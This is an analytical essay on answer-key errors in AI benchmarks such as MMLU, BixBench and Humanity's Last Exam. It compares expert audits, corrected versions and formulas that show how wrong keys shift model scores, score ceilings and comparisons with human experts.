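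Dividing the 45 by all 1,000 questions gives 4.5%, which is slightly too low because the auditor never saw the five wrong keys that the model had matched. The gap is larger if the model's training data included the answer key. If the model matched 78% of the wrong keys, as one reward model did on existing benchmarks, the auditor could find only 11 of the 50, and the estimate would drop to 1.1%.

The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the questions that models got "right", and to weight each group by its size. Nananukul and Kejriwal did part of this by checking 60 solved questions. No objection to any of the 60 held up, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be close to 5%. The 60 came from 1,448 questions that every model solved, so about 70 of those could be flawed, more than the 65 in the group that every model missed. Another 1,076 questions fell outside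 the three groups, and the auditor checked none of them.

A model may also be poorly suited to auditing this group, because it can reproduce the misconception that led both the author and the other models to the wrong answer. The human reviewers of BioEVAL wanted to change a quarter of the easy questions they reviewed. They may have applied a stricter standard for wording, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, a clean result from a model is weaker evidence than one from people who know the field.

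### When the key depends on an unstated step

BixBench tests whether AI agents, which can run code and use tools, can analyse biological data. It has 205 questions, and its answer keys come from analyses that researchers had already done. The company Phylo published Verified-50, a subset of 50 questions that domain experts reviewed again. The experts revised 17 of them, changing the question, the key or both.

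*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these revisions to test an automated auditing tool. Some of the team work at Phylo. In their examples, the key depended on a step that the question did not mention, a flaw that is rare in exam questions. One question asked for the correlation between the length of genes and their average activity, but the program that produced the key had first filtered out some of the genes. Another asked for a comparison of patients with healthy controls, but the program had also adjusted for sex. Both keys were correct for the analysis that the question writer had run, but a solver who followed the question as written could get a different number.

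DeepAutonomy's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) makes the same complaint about BixBench. It adds that some DNA-sequence design questions in LAB-Bench 2, another biology test, have several valid answers, although the key allows only one. DeepAutonomy builds an agent that takes these tests, so it benefits if people blame the key for the agent's wrong answers. But its account of BixBench agrees with the experts' revisions.

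The 17 revisions are 34% of the subset. That rate applies to all 205 BixBench questions only if these 50 are typical. It also depends on the reviewers, who sometimes revised a question unnecessarily and sometimes missed an error. In one case they added an instruction to report a decimal instead of a percentage, although the grading model already accepted either. In another they overlooked a program that silently dropped two samples, though all five models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors noticed the missing samples.

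Together, those five models found 20 of the 24 separate problems that the experts had corrected, for less than $15. The best single model found 13. The models also flagged many other possible problems, which Tu and colleagues reviewed by hand, judging five more clusters likely to be real. They also ran the tool on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis that nine subject experts had helped validate, and the test's makers confirmed 12 defects. In one, the instructions required chemical structures in a standard text notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names.

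### Faults in the audits themselves

An audit can also fail because of its own software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented this in *Auditing the Audit*, using their own audit of five safety tests. Theirs was a perturbation audit, which edits each question and measures how the score changes, rather than a check of the answer keys. Formatting edits should not change the score, but edits that reverse a question's meaning usually should.

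One of the team's edits changed the answer options' labels, but the scoring program built its questions from a different part of the data. As a result, every "edited" question on two of the tests was identical to the original, which would have made the models look perfectly stable. Another program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing the first fault, the team introduced another that set the measured effects to exactly zero. They noticed it only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after a rerun.

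The two remaining faults were statistical. One was treating each question and its edited version as unrelated, which inflated the uncertainty. The other was using a measure that gave fair models a low score on a test of social bias, where models should not react to the edit. Li, Fan and Zhuang studied only two models and limit their conclusions to perturbation audits, but audits of answer keys share some parts with these, such as programs that extract answers and calculate scores.

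MMLU-Redux probably contains a fault of this sort. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones, and they cite the drop to show how much errors matter. The two scores cannot both come from the same answers. The sample had 83 sound questions, and 43% of them is 36. Even if GPT-4 had matched the key on all 48 other questions, it would have scored 84 out of 131, or 64%. A failure to read some of the model's answers would explain the gap, but would not affect the 6.49%, which comes from the annotators' labels.

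The table below lists what each audit found. "Flawed" includes questions with unclear wording or more than one defensible answer. The last column gives wrong keys separately where the auditors counted them.

| Test | Who checked | How they chose the items | Share flawed | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14 authors of the audit | 100 at random from each of 57 subjects | 6.49% (weighted) | 1.42% |
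| MMLU, virology | The same team | 100 at random from 166 | 57% | 33% |
| Four medical tests | Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer | All 107 that twelve models missed | 61% | 17% |
| Four medical tests | The same reviewers | All 445 on which the leading models disagreed | 13% | 1% |
| Four medical tests | The same reviewers | 60 at random from 1,448 that all models solved | 0% | 0% |
| BioEVAL | Specialists from the participating groups | The 20 that the fewest models got right | 80% | Not counted |
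| BioEVAL | The same specialists | 20 that all models got right | 25% | Not counted |
| BixBench | Domain experts | The 50 questions in Phylo's subset, of 205 | 34% | Not counted |

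## Chemistry and biology reviews of Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers have checked far more questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) than the 40 that specialists rechecked in BioEVAL. HLE's chemistry and biology questions led to a public dispute. In July 2025, an outside company reported that 29% of them had answers that conflicted with published research. HLE's makers ran their own check and arrived at about 18%. A later team examined all 2,500 questions in every subject and accepted only 668 without changes. Each group counted something different, so the results differ less than they appear to.

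### What FutureHouse counted

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, ran them on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some of the recorded answers looked wrong. It then had specialists in both fields check the answers and the question writers' explanations. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a news report on the review, describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. FutureHouse found that 29% of the text-only questions, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers.

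The 29% measures conflicts with the literature, which are not quite the same as wrong keys. Andrew White's announcement for FutureHouse was titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, and The Decoder used "wrong or misleading" in its headline. Both go a little beyond the measurement. Papers can be mistaken, out of date or in conflict with each other, so some of the keys they contradict may be correct. This kind of check can also miss a wrong key if nobody has published on the subject. The 29% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of wrong keys.

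FutureHouse's 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points may also be too narrow. At a rate of 29%, a random sample needs about 580 questions for a margin that small, unless it covers a large part of the questions in the group. A sample a quarter of that size has a margin of about 7 points, giving an interval of 22% to 36%.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on HLE's demand for questions that defeat the leading models, which it thought had produced trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. That may be part of the cause, but screening questions against models would have raised the share of wrong answer keys even if no author had tried to trick anyone.

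### Ampules, snakeflies and a rare element

FutureHouse published some of the questions it objected to, and they show quite different problems.

One question asks how long a single-dose ampule may be used after being punctured in a sterile environment. An ampule is a small sealed container, usually made of glass, that cannot be resealed once opened. The keyed answer is one hour. In the explanation, the question's author conceded that using the ampule immediately is best practice, but cited a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of standards for medicines, as allowing an hour.

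FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, not ampules. The correct answer would then be to use the ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. If they are right, the answer key is wrong. The question is clear enough, and its answer depends on one document, so anyone who has that document can check it.

FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake, a slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator that is easy to misread as giving ampules an hour. Literature-search tools often found that slide and repeated the one-hour answer. They would have earned the point by making the same mistake as the question's author, so an auditor who rechecked only the questions they missed would have skipped this one.

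Another question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded feeding on. The options are nectar, the pollen of a New Zealand tree, fungus, the leaves of a New Zealand shrub, aphids from another New Zealand tree, and two combinations of these. The keyed answer is nectar. According to the author, several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and the New Zealand options must be wrong because no snakefly has ever been found there.

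The reviewers could not find those papers. They found a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects, which reported aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar. They also found a review that mentioned nectar only for a related group. They acknowledged that the papers the author had in mind might exist.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about the ampule. The question is about what people have *recorded*, so a single obscure observation would make the key correct, and a failed search can't rule one out. The other options also support the author's answer. Anyone who knows that snakeflies don't live in New Zealand can eliminate every option except nectar and fungus, and nectar is the more plausible of the two. The explanation isn't quite right, because according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, although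 the insects did not establish themselves. The snakefly question is best described as disputed, since neither its author nor its reviewers have produced evidence that settles the matter.

A chemistry question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to call noble, and that published tables of the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. The main defect is the question's ambiguity, since the facts about oganesson are hardly in dispute and the answer depends on what the author meant by "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter".

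If all three questions count towards a 29% rate of "conflict with the literature", that rate combines defects with very different consequences. A better reading of the standard would fix the ampule question, and more precise wording would fix the oganesson question, but fixing the snakefly question would require a paper that may not exist.

### The reply from HLE's makers

Phan and colleagues revised their paper after FutureHouse's review. They had specialists recheck a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the specialists disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them, slightly more than the 15.4% estimated for the whole public set. Phan and colleagues consider such rates normal for difficult benchmarks written by experts, citing earlier work in which physicians often disagreed about complex health topics.

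Phan and colleagues also gave three reasons why an outside reviewer can easily overestimate the number of errors. The most important is that one reviewer is often not enough. In several cases, one of their reviewers knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. They calculated that the error rate would have risen from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they regard as close to the one FutureHouse used.

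Another reason is that HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own research. A chemist may know from years of lab work that a reaction fails under certain conditions, even though no one has published it. A literature search will find nothing to support that answer and may find a textbook that contradicts it. This is a good argument against treating every conflict with the literature as an error, but a reviewer can't tell whether the chemist is right or drew the wrong conclusion from a contaminated reagent.

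Finally, some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the available options. Phan and colleagues say that some outside reviewers looked for sources that supported the answer on its own, when they should have compared it with the alternatives. The snakefly question fits this description well. But the argument applies only to multiple-choice questions, which make up just 24% of HLE. HLE's own reviewers were also told to look for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and an answer that is merely better than the other options doesn't meet that standard.

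### One objection or several

The two headline rates, the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, are 11 points apart. At least one of the makers' experts objected to 25 of every 100 questions, and the makers counted 18 of those. Counting all 25 would narrow the gap to four points. If FutureHouse's objections had gone through the same process and been upheld equally often, its rate would have dropped to about 21%.

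The remaining gap between 25% and 29% is small enough to be mostly chance, especially if FutureHouse's margin of error should be wider. The two groups may also have looked at different questions. Counting single objections rather than confirmed ones probably explains more of the overall gap than anything else, although FutureHouse did not always rely on one opinion. It had an outside expert confirm its reading of the ampule rule.

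The 18% figure isn't necessarily the better estimate of the share of wrong keys. Requiring several experts to object removes false alarms, but it also removes correct objections that only one expert had the knowledge to make. In an invented example, three reviewers independently check 100 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key. Each reviewer notices a wrong key 60% of the time and mistakenly objects to a correct one 5% of the time.

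| Rule for flagging a question | Wrong keys flagged, of 20 | Sound keys flagged, of 80 | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| At least two reviewers object | 13 | 1 | 14 |

The true number is 20, so counting every objection gives ten too many, and requiring two objections gives six too few. Reviewers can do better than either rule by sharing their evidence, because someone who finds the decisive paper can convince the rest. The old papers that Phan and colleagues mention suggest that this happened at least sometimes. But those papers supported keys that reviewers had objected to. A lone expert who sees that a key is wrong may find it harder to persuade colleagues who found nothing wrong with it.

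A better count would not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what expert disagreement means. Phan and colleagues consider an 18% disagreement rate normal at the edge of human knowledge. They may well be right, but a question on which specialists can't agree is still a poor exam question, because a model has to match one specialist's answer to get the point. FutureHouse went too far in the other direction when it described answers that conflict with published papers as likely wrong. Knowing how many of the bad keys are plainly wrong and how many are matters of opinion would be more useful for interpreting a score, but neither the 18% nor the 29% figure separates the two.

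### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba came closer to an answer with HLE-Verified, because they judged each question, its key and its explanation separately. Most of the specialists they recruited had a master's degree or a doctorate in a relevant field.

In the first stage, outside specialists reviewed all three parts. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and another model compared their answers with the key. Zhai and colleagues' own experts made the decision after looking at the reviews and the models' results. If strong models kept missing a question, the experts might recheck the key, but they did not treat agreement among the models as proof that the key was right.

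The second stage was for questions that looked flawed but repairable. Two teams of outside experts independently proposed corrections, models could add others, and the internal experts chose from the proposals or combined them. The corrections were supposed to change as little as possible and keep what the question was testing.

| Result | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
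| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and finding no defect was not enough. They reasoned that a flawed question in the final set does more damage than the loss of a good one. That is a sensible way to build a clean test, but it means the 73% in the table, the share of questions they did not accept unchanged, can't be used as an error rate for HLE's keys.

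Many of the 689 uncertain questions are probably in that category because the team lacked the expertise to judge them. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that had failed the first check stayed uncertain, and the experts judged almost none of the explanations for these questions definitely wrong.

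Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on text-only questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer key, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. The edited questions must therefore make up about 26% of the text-only set (10 divided by 38). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison. If questions with images are similar, roughly two-fifths of the revisions changed only the explanation.

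Even the 26% includes repairs to wording and notation. In one chemistry question, the masses of a protein and a lipid did not add up to the stated total because the author had used the wrong molecular masses. The experts corrected the numbers. They recorded a factual error in the question and a faulty explanation, but no defect in the answer.

### Biology keys that failed the first check

The biology and medicine results are the most useful part of HLE-Verified for judging other biology tests. Of the biology and medicine questions that HLE-Verified did not accept unchanged, over 92% were sound as questions. Their answer keys were correct in only 58.6% of cases, wrong in 38.2% and uncertain in the remaining 3% or so.

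These percentages show that an item could have a correct key and still not be accepted unchanged. If at least 92% of the questions were sound and 58.6% of the keys were correct, then at least half of the items had both a sound question and a correct key. Most of these probably failed because of their explanations, since the experts rejected 66% of the explanations in this group. An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, but the team treated a bad explanation as a possible sign of a deeper problem, so the item had to go through another check.

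The chemistry results were somewhat different, with 73% of the questions sound and 67% of the keys correct among items that failed the first check. Notation problems were more common in chemistry, as one would expect where a misplaced symbol can turn one compound into another.

The 38.2% leaves out the biology questions that passed the first check, so it can't be compared directly with FutureHouse's 29%. If biology questions failed that check 73% of the time, as HLE questions did overall, then about 28% of all biology and medicine keys were wrong.

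| Review | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts directly with published papers | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree with the key | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | The same subset | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Biology and medicine questions that failed the first check | Key is wrong | 38.2% |
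| Calculated from Zhai and colleagues | All biology and medicine questions | Key is wrong, assuming an average failure rate | About 28% |

The close agreement between 28% and 29% may be partly luck. The share of biology questions that failed could easily have been higher or lower than average, and FutureHouse's percentage also includes chemistry. The two reviews also weren't fully independent. Zhai and colleagues cite FutureHouse's review as one of the reasons for their project, so their experts may have known about its objections.

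HLE-Verified weakens the claim that the trouble with HLE's biology questions is mostly ordinary disagreement among experts. Such disagreement should have left many of the keys marked uncertain, as happened in engineering, but the experts could decide nearly all of them and found more than a third wrong. When they classified the defects in the biology answers they revised, 97% were incorrect, and hardly any were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. One of the errors was in a question that doesn't depend on a specialist's lab experience. It described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells that runs through the brainstem. The experts changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

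The makers' argument about undocumented research experience applies to this team too, because it did not ask question authors to respond. An author who knew something unpublished could not have defended the key. The team's experts rated few keys as uncertain, but overconfident experts would have done the same. A fair conclusion is that many of HLE's biology keys are plainly wrong, probably more than the makers' reply suggests, but that nobody has established a precise share.

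HLE's physics questions also have problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics answer keys were incorrect or physically impossible.

### How the corrections changed the scores

Zhai and colleagues ran models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original and the corrected text-only questions, five times each, and averaged the results. They reported a typical gain of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or key they had changed. The table shows results for five of the models.

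| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Edited items, original | Edited items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The models' ranking did not change, although the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five. The largest gains on the edited items were in physics and in biology and medicine.

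After the corrections, most of the models did better on the edited items than on the rest of the test. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the edited items right and about 40% of the others. The difference was larger for Grok 4.1, which got 43% of the edited items right and about 24% of the others. This seems odd at first, because there is no obvious reason why experts would make more mistakes on easy questions.

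This pattern is what one would expect if model screening had concentrated wrong answer keys in HLE. Screening kept easy questions out unless their keys were wrong, so a question may become easy again once someone corrects its key.

Two other things could produce the same pattern. The unedited items include the uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among them still lower the models' scores. More worryingly, models took part in the corrections. A model that proposed repairs had access to earlier models' answers to the question, and another model helped to choose among the proposed repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they tended to accept an answer that several models had given, the next models to take the test would naturally agree with the new key. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore come from keys that were changed to match the models' answers without becoming more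 correct. To find out how many, someone would have to correct a sample of the keys without seeing any model's answer.

Models taking HLE also state how confident they are in each answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of. On the edited items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 (lower is better). Much of its apparent overconfidence had come from confident answers that didn't match the old key. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average when the experts repaired a faulty question. They suggest using unusually low confidence to find badly worded items. This would help less with wrong keys, because a model can be confident in a correct answer that doesn't match the key.

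### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

In the revised paper, Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that they would update regularly in response to feedback and extend with new questions. They have since launched it. A rolling version allows the key to be corrected when an outsider objects, which a fixed dataset does not. But two scores from different months may refer to different questions and keys, so a developer who reports a score also has to say which version the model took. The original 2,500 questions, including their mistakes, remain available for comparison with older results.

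The makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index for comparing models. Half of the 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one attempt at each question, may not use tools, and write out their answers, which another model compares with the key.

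Scores on HLE-Diamond can't be compared with scores on the original HLE to measure progress, because the smaller, cleaner set may be easier or harder than the original. How much cleaner it is depends on how its makers selected the 1,000 questions. If they kept questions whose keys held up when specialists solved them again, wrong keys should be much rarer than before. If they also favoured questions that the newest models still got wrong, some of the errors would come back, for the same reason that the first screening concentrated them. The knowledge half needs particular attention, because a reviewer can often check a reasoning question by working through it, but checking a question like the one about snakeflies depends on finding the right source.

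HLE-Diamond is public, so anyone who doubts an answer in the key can check it the way FutureHouse did. In the same update, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, its own 3,000-question knowledge test. That test is private, so outsiders have to rely on the company to find any further errors.

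## How uncaught key errors change a score and its ceiling

Uncaught key errors affect the score of every model that takes the test, but not equally. The effect depends on how many keys are wrong, how accurate the model is, and how often its answers match the wrong keys. Developers usually publish only the score, so readers have to infer the effect from it.

### From accuracy to score

Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key. On the other items, the model gives the correct answer with frequency $a$, its accuracy, and gets the point each time. On the miskeyed items it gets the point only when its answer matches the wrong key, which happens with frequency $m$. The reported score is therefore

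$$S=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

Suppose that 10 keys in a 100-item test are wrong and that a model correctly answers 80% of the other 90 items, earning 72 points. If it also matches one of the wrong keys, it scores 73%, seven points below its accuracy on the items with correct keys.

A model that is always right has $a=1$ and $m=0$, so it scores $1-e$, the *score ceiling*. The ceiling is 90% in the example, and a model can exceed it only by giving some wrong answers.

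Solving the equation for accuracy gives

$$a=\frac{S-e\,m}{1-e}$$

The table applies this to a model with a reported score of 60%. The error rates come from the audits of MMLU (about 2% for key errors, 6.5% for all flaws) and from the two competing estimates for HLE's chemistry and biology questions (18% and 29%). Of the three matching rates, 5% is plausible when models write out their own answers. The other two come from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which reports 38% for most reward models and 78% for one outlier.

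| Share of wrong keys | Ceiling | Accuracy if $m$ = 5% | Accuracy if $m$ = 38% | Accuracy if $m$ = 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| 6.5% | 93.5% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| 18% | 82% | 72% | 65% | 56% |
| 29% | 71% | 82% | 69% | 53% |

When few keys are wrong, the score is close to the model's accuracy, whatever the matching rate. When 29% are wrong, the same 60% score could come from a model that is right 82% of the time or only 53% of the time. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing, or guessing, how often the model repeats the key's mistakes, as well as knowing the key's error rate.

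The formula also requires that $e$ count only keys that a correct answer cannot match. Many flawed items have keys that a correct answer can match. For example, when a question leaves out an assumption, a model may make the usual one and reach the recorded answer. Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions of CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of solids and similar materials, and found 30 of them flawed. If correct answers could not have matched any of those 30 keys, the ceiling would have been 40%. But GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61% on the original questions, so it must have matched the keys of at least ten flawed questions on an average attempt. Using a test's whole rate of flawed items as $e$ therefore underestimates the ceiling.

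A test's owner can estimate the ceiling by checking a sample of the keys. *TamilEOT* (2026) does this for a test in which programs detect whether a speaker in a Tamil telephone recording has finished. One person listened to 197 clips. The recorded labels were right for 99.3% of the clips on which two sources of labels had agreed and for 93.5% of those on which they had disagreed. Weighting these rates by the size of the two groups gives a ceiling of about 97.1%. The best model scored 86%, so wrong labels were not limiting its score. The check itself needed correcting, because three of the listener's 197 judgements turned out to be wrong.

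### Wrong keys among a strong model's misses

As a model improves, it misses fewer of the sound items, but it goes on losing points on the miskeyed ones. The share of its apparent failures that fall on miskeyed items is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{1-S}$$

With 10% wrong keys and a matching rate of 5%, the share grows like this:

| Accuracy on sound items | Reported score | Share of misses that fall on miskeyed items |
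|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 91% |

If one in ten answer keys is wrong, the key errors are a minor problem when models fail half the test, but they account for most of the apparent mistakes once models answer nearly every question correctly.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) measured this on fifteen older tests that leading models had almost mastered. Developers had begun to drop such tests, commonly assuming that the remaining failures came from bad questions and keys. The team gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that any of them got wrong. In the fourteen tests without pictures, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected 26 keys. One corrected question, from a set of children's arithmetic problems called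 SVAMP, stated that someone had 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the original key was 2.

After the cleaning, the average number of errors per model on SVAMP fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three-quarters of the apparent failures had come from the test. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell only slightly, from 16.6 to 15.0.

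Bad questions explained most of the failures on some tests, but they also hid real mistakes by the models. One sentence in the pronoun test said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and most of the models thought "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Another model, when working out how many buses a school needed, sometimes divided correctly, got exactly 737, and then rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems like this and found that the model made the mistake about 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones need the same scrutiny. When a model scores 95% on a test with some wrong keys, someone still has to check the other 5% for real mistakes.

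Vendrow and colleagues' counts are lower bounds, as in any audit that checks only misses. Cleaning can also introduce mistakes. Gema and colleagues had already audited 100 of the maths questions as part of their work on MMLU. The two teams agreed on 99, but Vendrow and colleagues concluded that the earlier annotator had replaced a correct key with a wrong one on the other question.

### What a high score rules out

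The same formula sets a limit on how many keys can be wrong. No model can be right on more than all of the sound items, so

$$e\le\frac{1-S}{1-m}$$

If a model scores 90% and never matches a wrong key, at most 10% of the keys can be wrong. If it matches 5% of the wrong keys, the limit rises to 10.5%. A reader can calculate this limit from a published score without seeing the questions, and the highest score on a test gives the lowest limit.

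A language test shows how close the limit can come to the actual share of wrong keys. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a system chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "fields" around a village church means enclosed farmland or an open plain. On a key that other researchers had revised in 2022, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8%, which implies that at most 8.2% of the keys were wrong. Philippov and colleagues then had three lexicographers review the items that looked most suspicious. They changed 211 keys, or 4.3% of the 4,861 items that remained in the test. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the lexicographers did not review the other 4,554 items.

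The limit becomes too loose to be useful if the model has learned the wrong keys or can look them up. It may have seen a leaked copy of the test, or it may find the source that misled the question's author, as literature-search tools did with HLE's ampule question. If the model matches 78% of the wrong keys, a score of 90% is compatible with 45% of all keys being wrong. A high score is therefore better evidence of correct keys if the model had no search tool, the questions were never public, and the answers were hard to match by luck.

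### When wrong keys raise a score

Another way to write the formula is $S=a-e(a-m)$. Wrong keys lower a model's score when it is right on sound items more often than it matches wrong keys, and raise it when $m$ is larger than $a$. A model that gets 50% of sound items right and matches 80% of the wrong keys scores 56% on a test where a fifth of the keys are wrong.

This can happen without any leak, if the model has picked up the same misconceptions as the question writers.

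Guo measured both effects on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. There, 51% of the best classifier's errors were on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct label. When Guo added the correct labels to the accepted answers, the classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo also kept the old labels, so the classifier still got credit for naming objects that were not in the picture.

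Guo then accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, and left out pictures that contained none of the possible classes. Under this stricter scoring, 26% of the classifier's errors were rescored as correct, and 13% of its successes were rescored as errors. Because it had many more successes than errors, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and its score went from 64.3% to 65.3%. Guo's figures imply that it had matched more than a third of the wrong labels. Most of the classifiers in the study had trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they may well have learned its labelling patterns along with the objects.

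Adding acceptable answers to a key can only raise scores. If the old wrong answer stays in the key, the correction will make every model look better than it is.

### Comparing a model with experts

Wrong keys matter most when the two groups being compared match them at different rates. If the subscript $M$ stands for a model and $H$ for human experts, the reported gap between them is

$$S_M-S_H=(1-e)(a_M-a_H)+e(m_M-m_H)$$

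The first term is the real difference in accuracy multiplied by the share of sound items. The second term does not depend on who is more accurate.

In an invented test of 100 items, 20 have wrong keys. On the items with correct keys, the model gets 80% right and the experts get 70%. The experts learned from the same textbooks as the question writers, so they match half of the wrong keys, while the model matches 5%.

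| | Points from 80 sound items | Points from 20 miskeyed items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 64 | 1 | 65% |
| Experts | 56 | 10 | 66% |

The model is ten points more accurate than the experts but scores one point lower. With these rates, the experts outscore the model once more than about 18% of the keys are wrong. A developer who uses the expert score as a threshold would conclude that the model has not reached it.

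This result depends heavily on the assumption that experts match 50% of the wrong keys. They will often match a wrong key if the error is a common belief in their field, but almost never if the author misplaced a decimal point. In the second case, their matching rate is as low as the model's, and the wrong keys only shrink the gap from ten points to eight. Wrong keys can also favor the model. If it has been exposed to the answer key and matches 78% of the wrong keys, while the experts match 5%, it will lead by almost 15 points even if both are right on 70% of the questions with correct keys.

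A reversal of this sort occurred between two kinds of software on the word-sense test. Philippov and colleagues scored each system's saved answers against three successive keys, so only the keys changed.

| System | Original key | 2022 revision | Lexicographers' revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
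| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH scored slightly higher than all three general models under the original key, but it trails them by about ten points under the latest one. Some of its original lead came from answers that matched labels lexicographers later rejected.

Specialised systems of this type learn from hand-labelled text, and those labels contain errors too. When Philippov and colleagues had leading models relabel such a training text and retrained three older systems on it, the systems improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled, so they had evidently learned some of the original errors. Human experts who trained on the same textbooks as the question writers could likewise share the writers' errors, although this study did not make that comparison between people and models.

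A panel built mainly around GPT-5.5 chose which items the lexicographers reviewed, which could have inflated GPT-5.5's score on the new key. But the lexicographers worked independently and could reject the panel's suggestions. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had finished, still gained 3.3 points from the last revision, compared with GPT-5.5's 3.8. The size of the reversal may depend on which items the panel picked, but its direction probably does not.

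### 98 failed physics questions

Most of a strong model's failures can come from flaws in the test, as the physics questions in HLE show. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and it failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physics PhD students reviewed those 98 and classified 86 as flawed, 4 as grader errors and 8 as real mistakes by the model.

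Some of the flaws were plain key errors. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the key was $-\sqrt{2}$. The author got the algebra right but made a mistake in the last line, which should have been $2-\sqrt{2}$. In one of the grader errors, the model used a minus sign to show that a force was attractive, while the key contained only the size of the force.

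The team removed the 86 flawed questions and reran the models on the remaining 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's score, averaged over four attempts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. It averaged about 96 answers marked correct out of 202 before the removal and about 91 out of 116 after, so the score rose because there were fewer questions.

| Model | Score on 202 questions | Right answers | Score on 116 questions | Right answers |
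|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 95.5 | 78.7% | 91.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 95.0 | 75.6% | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 82.8 | 64.9% | 75.3 |

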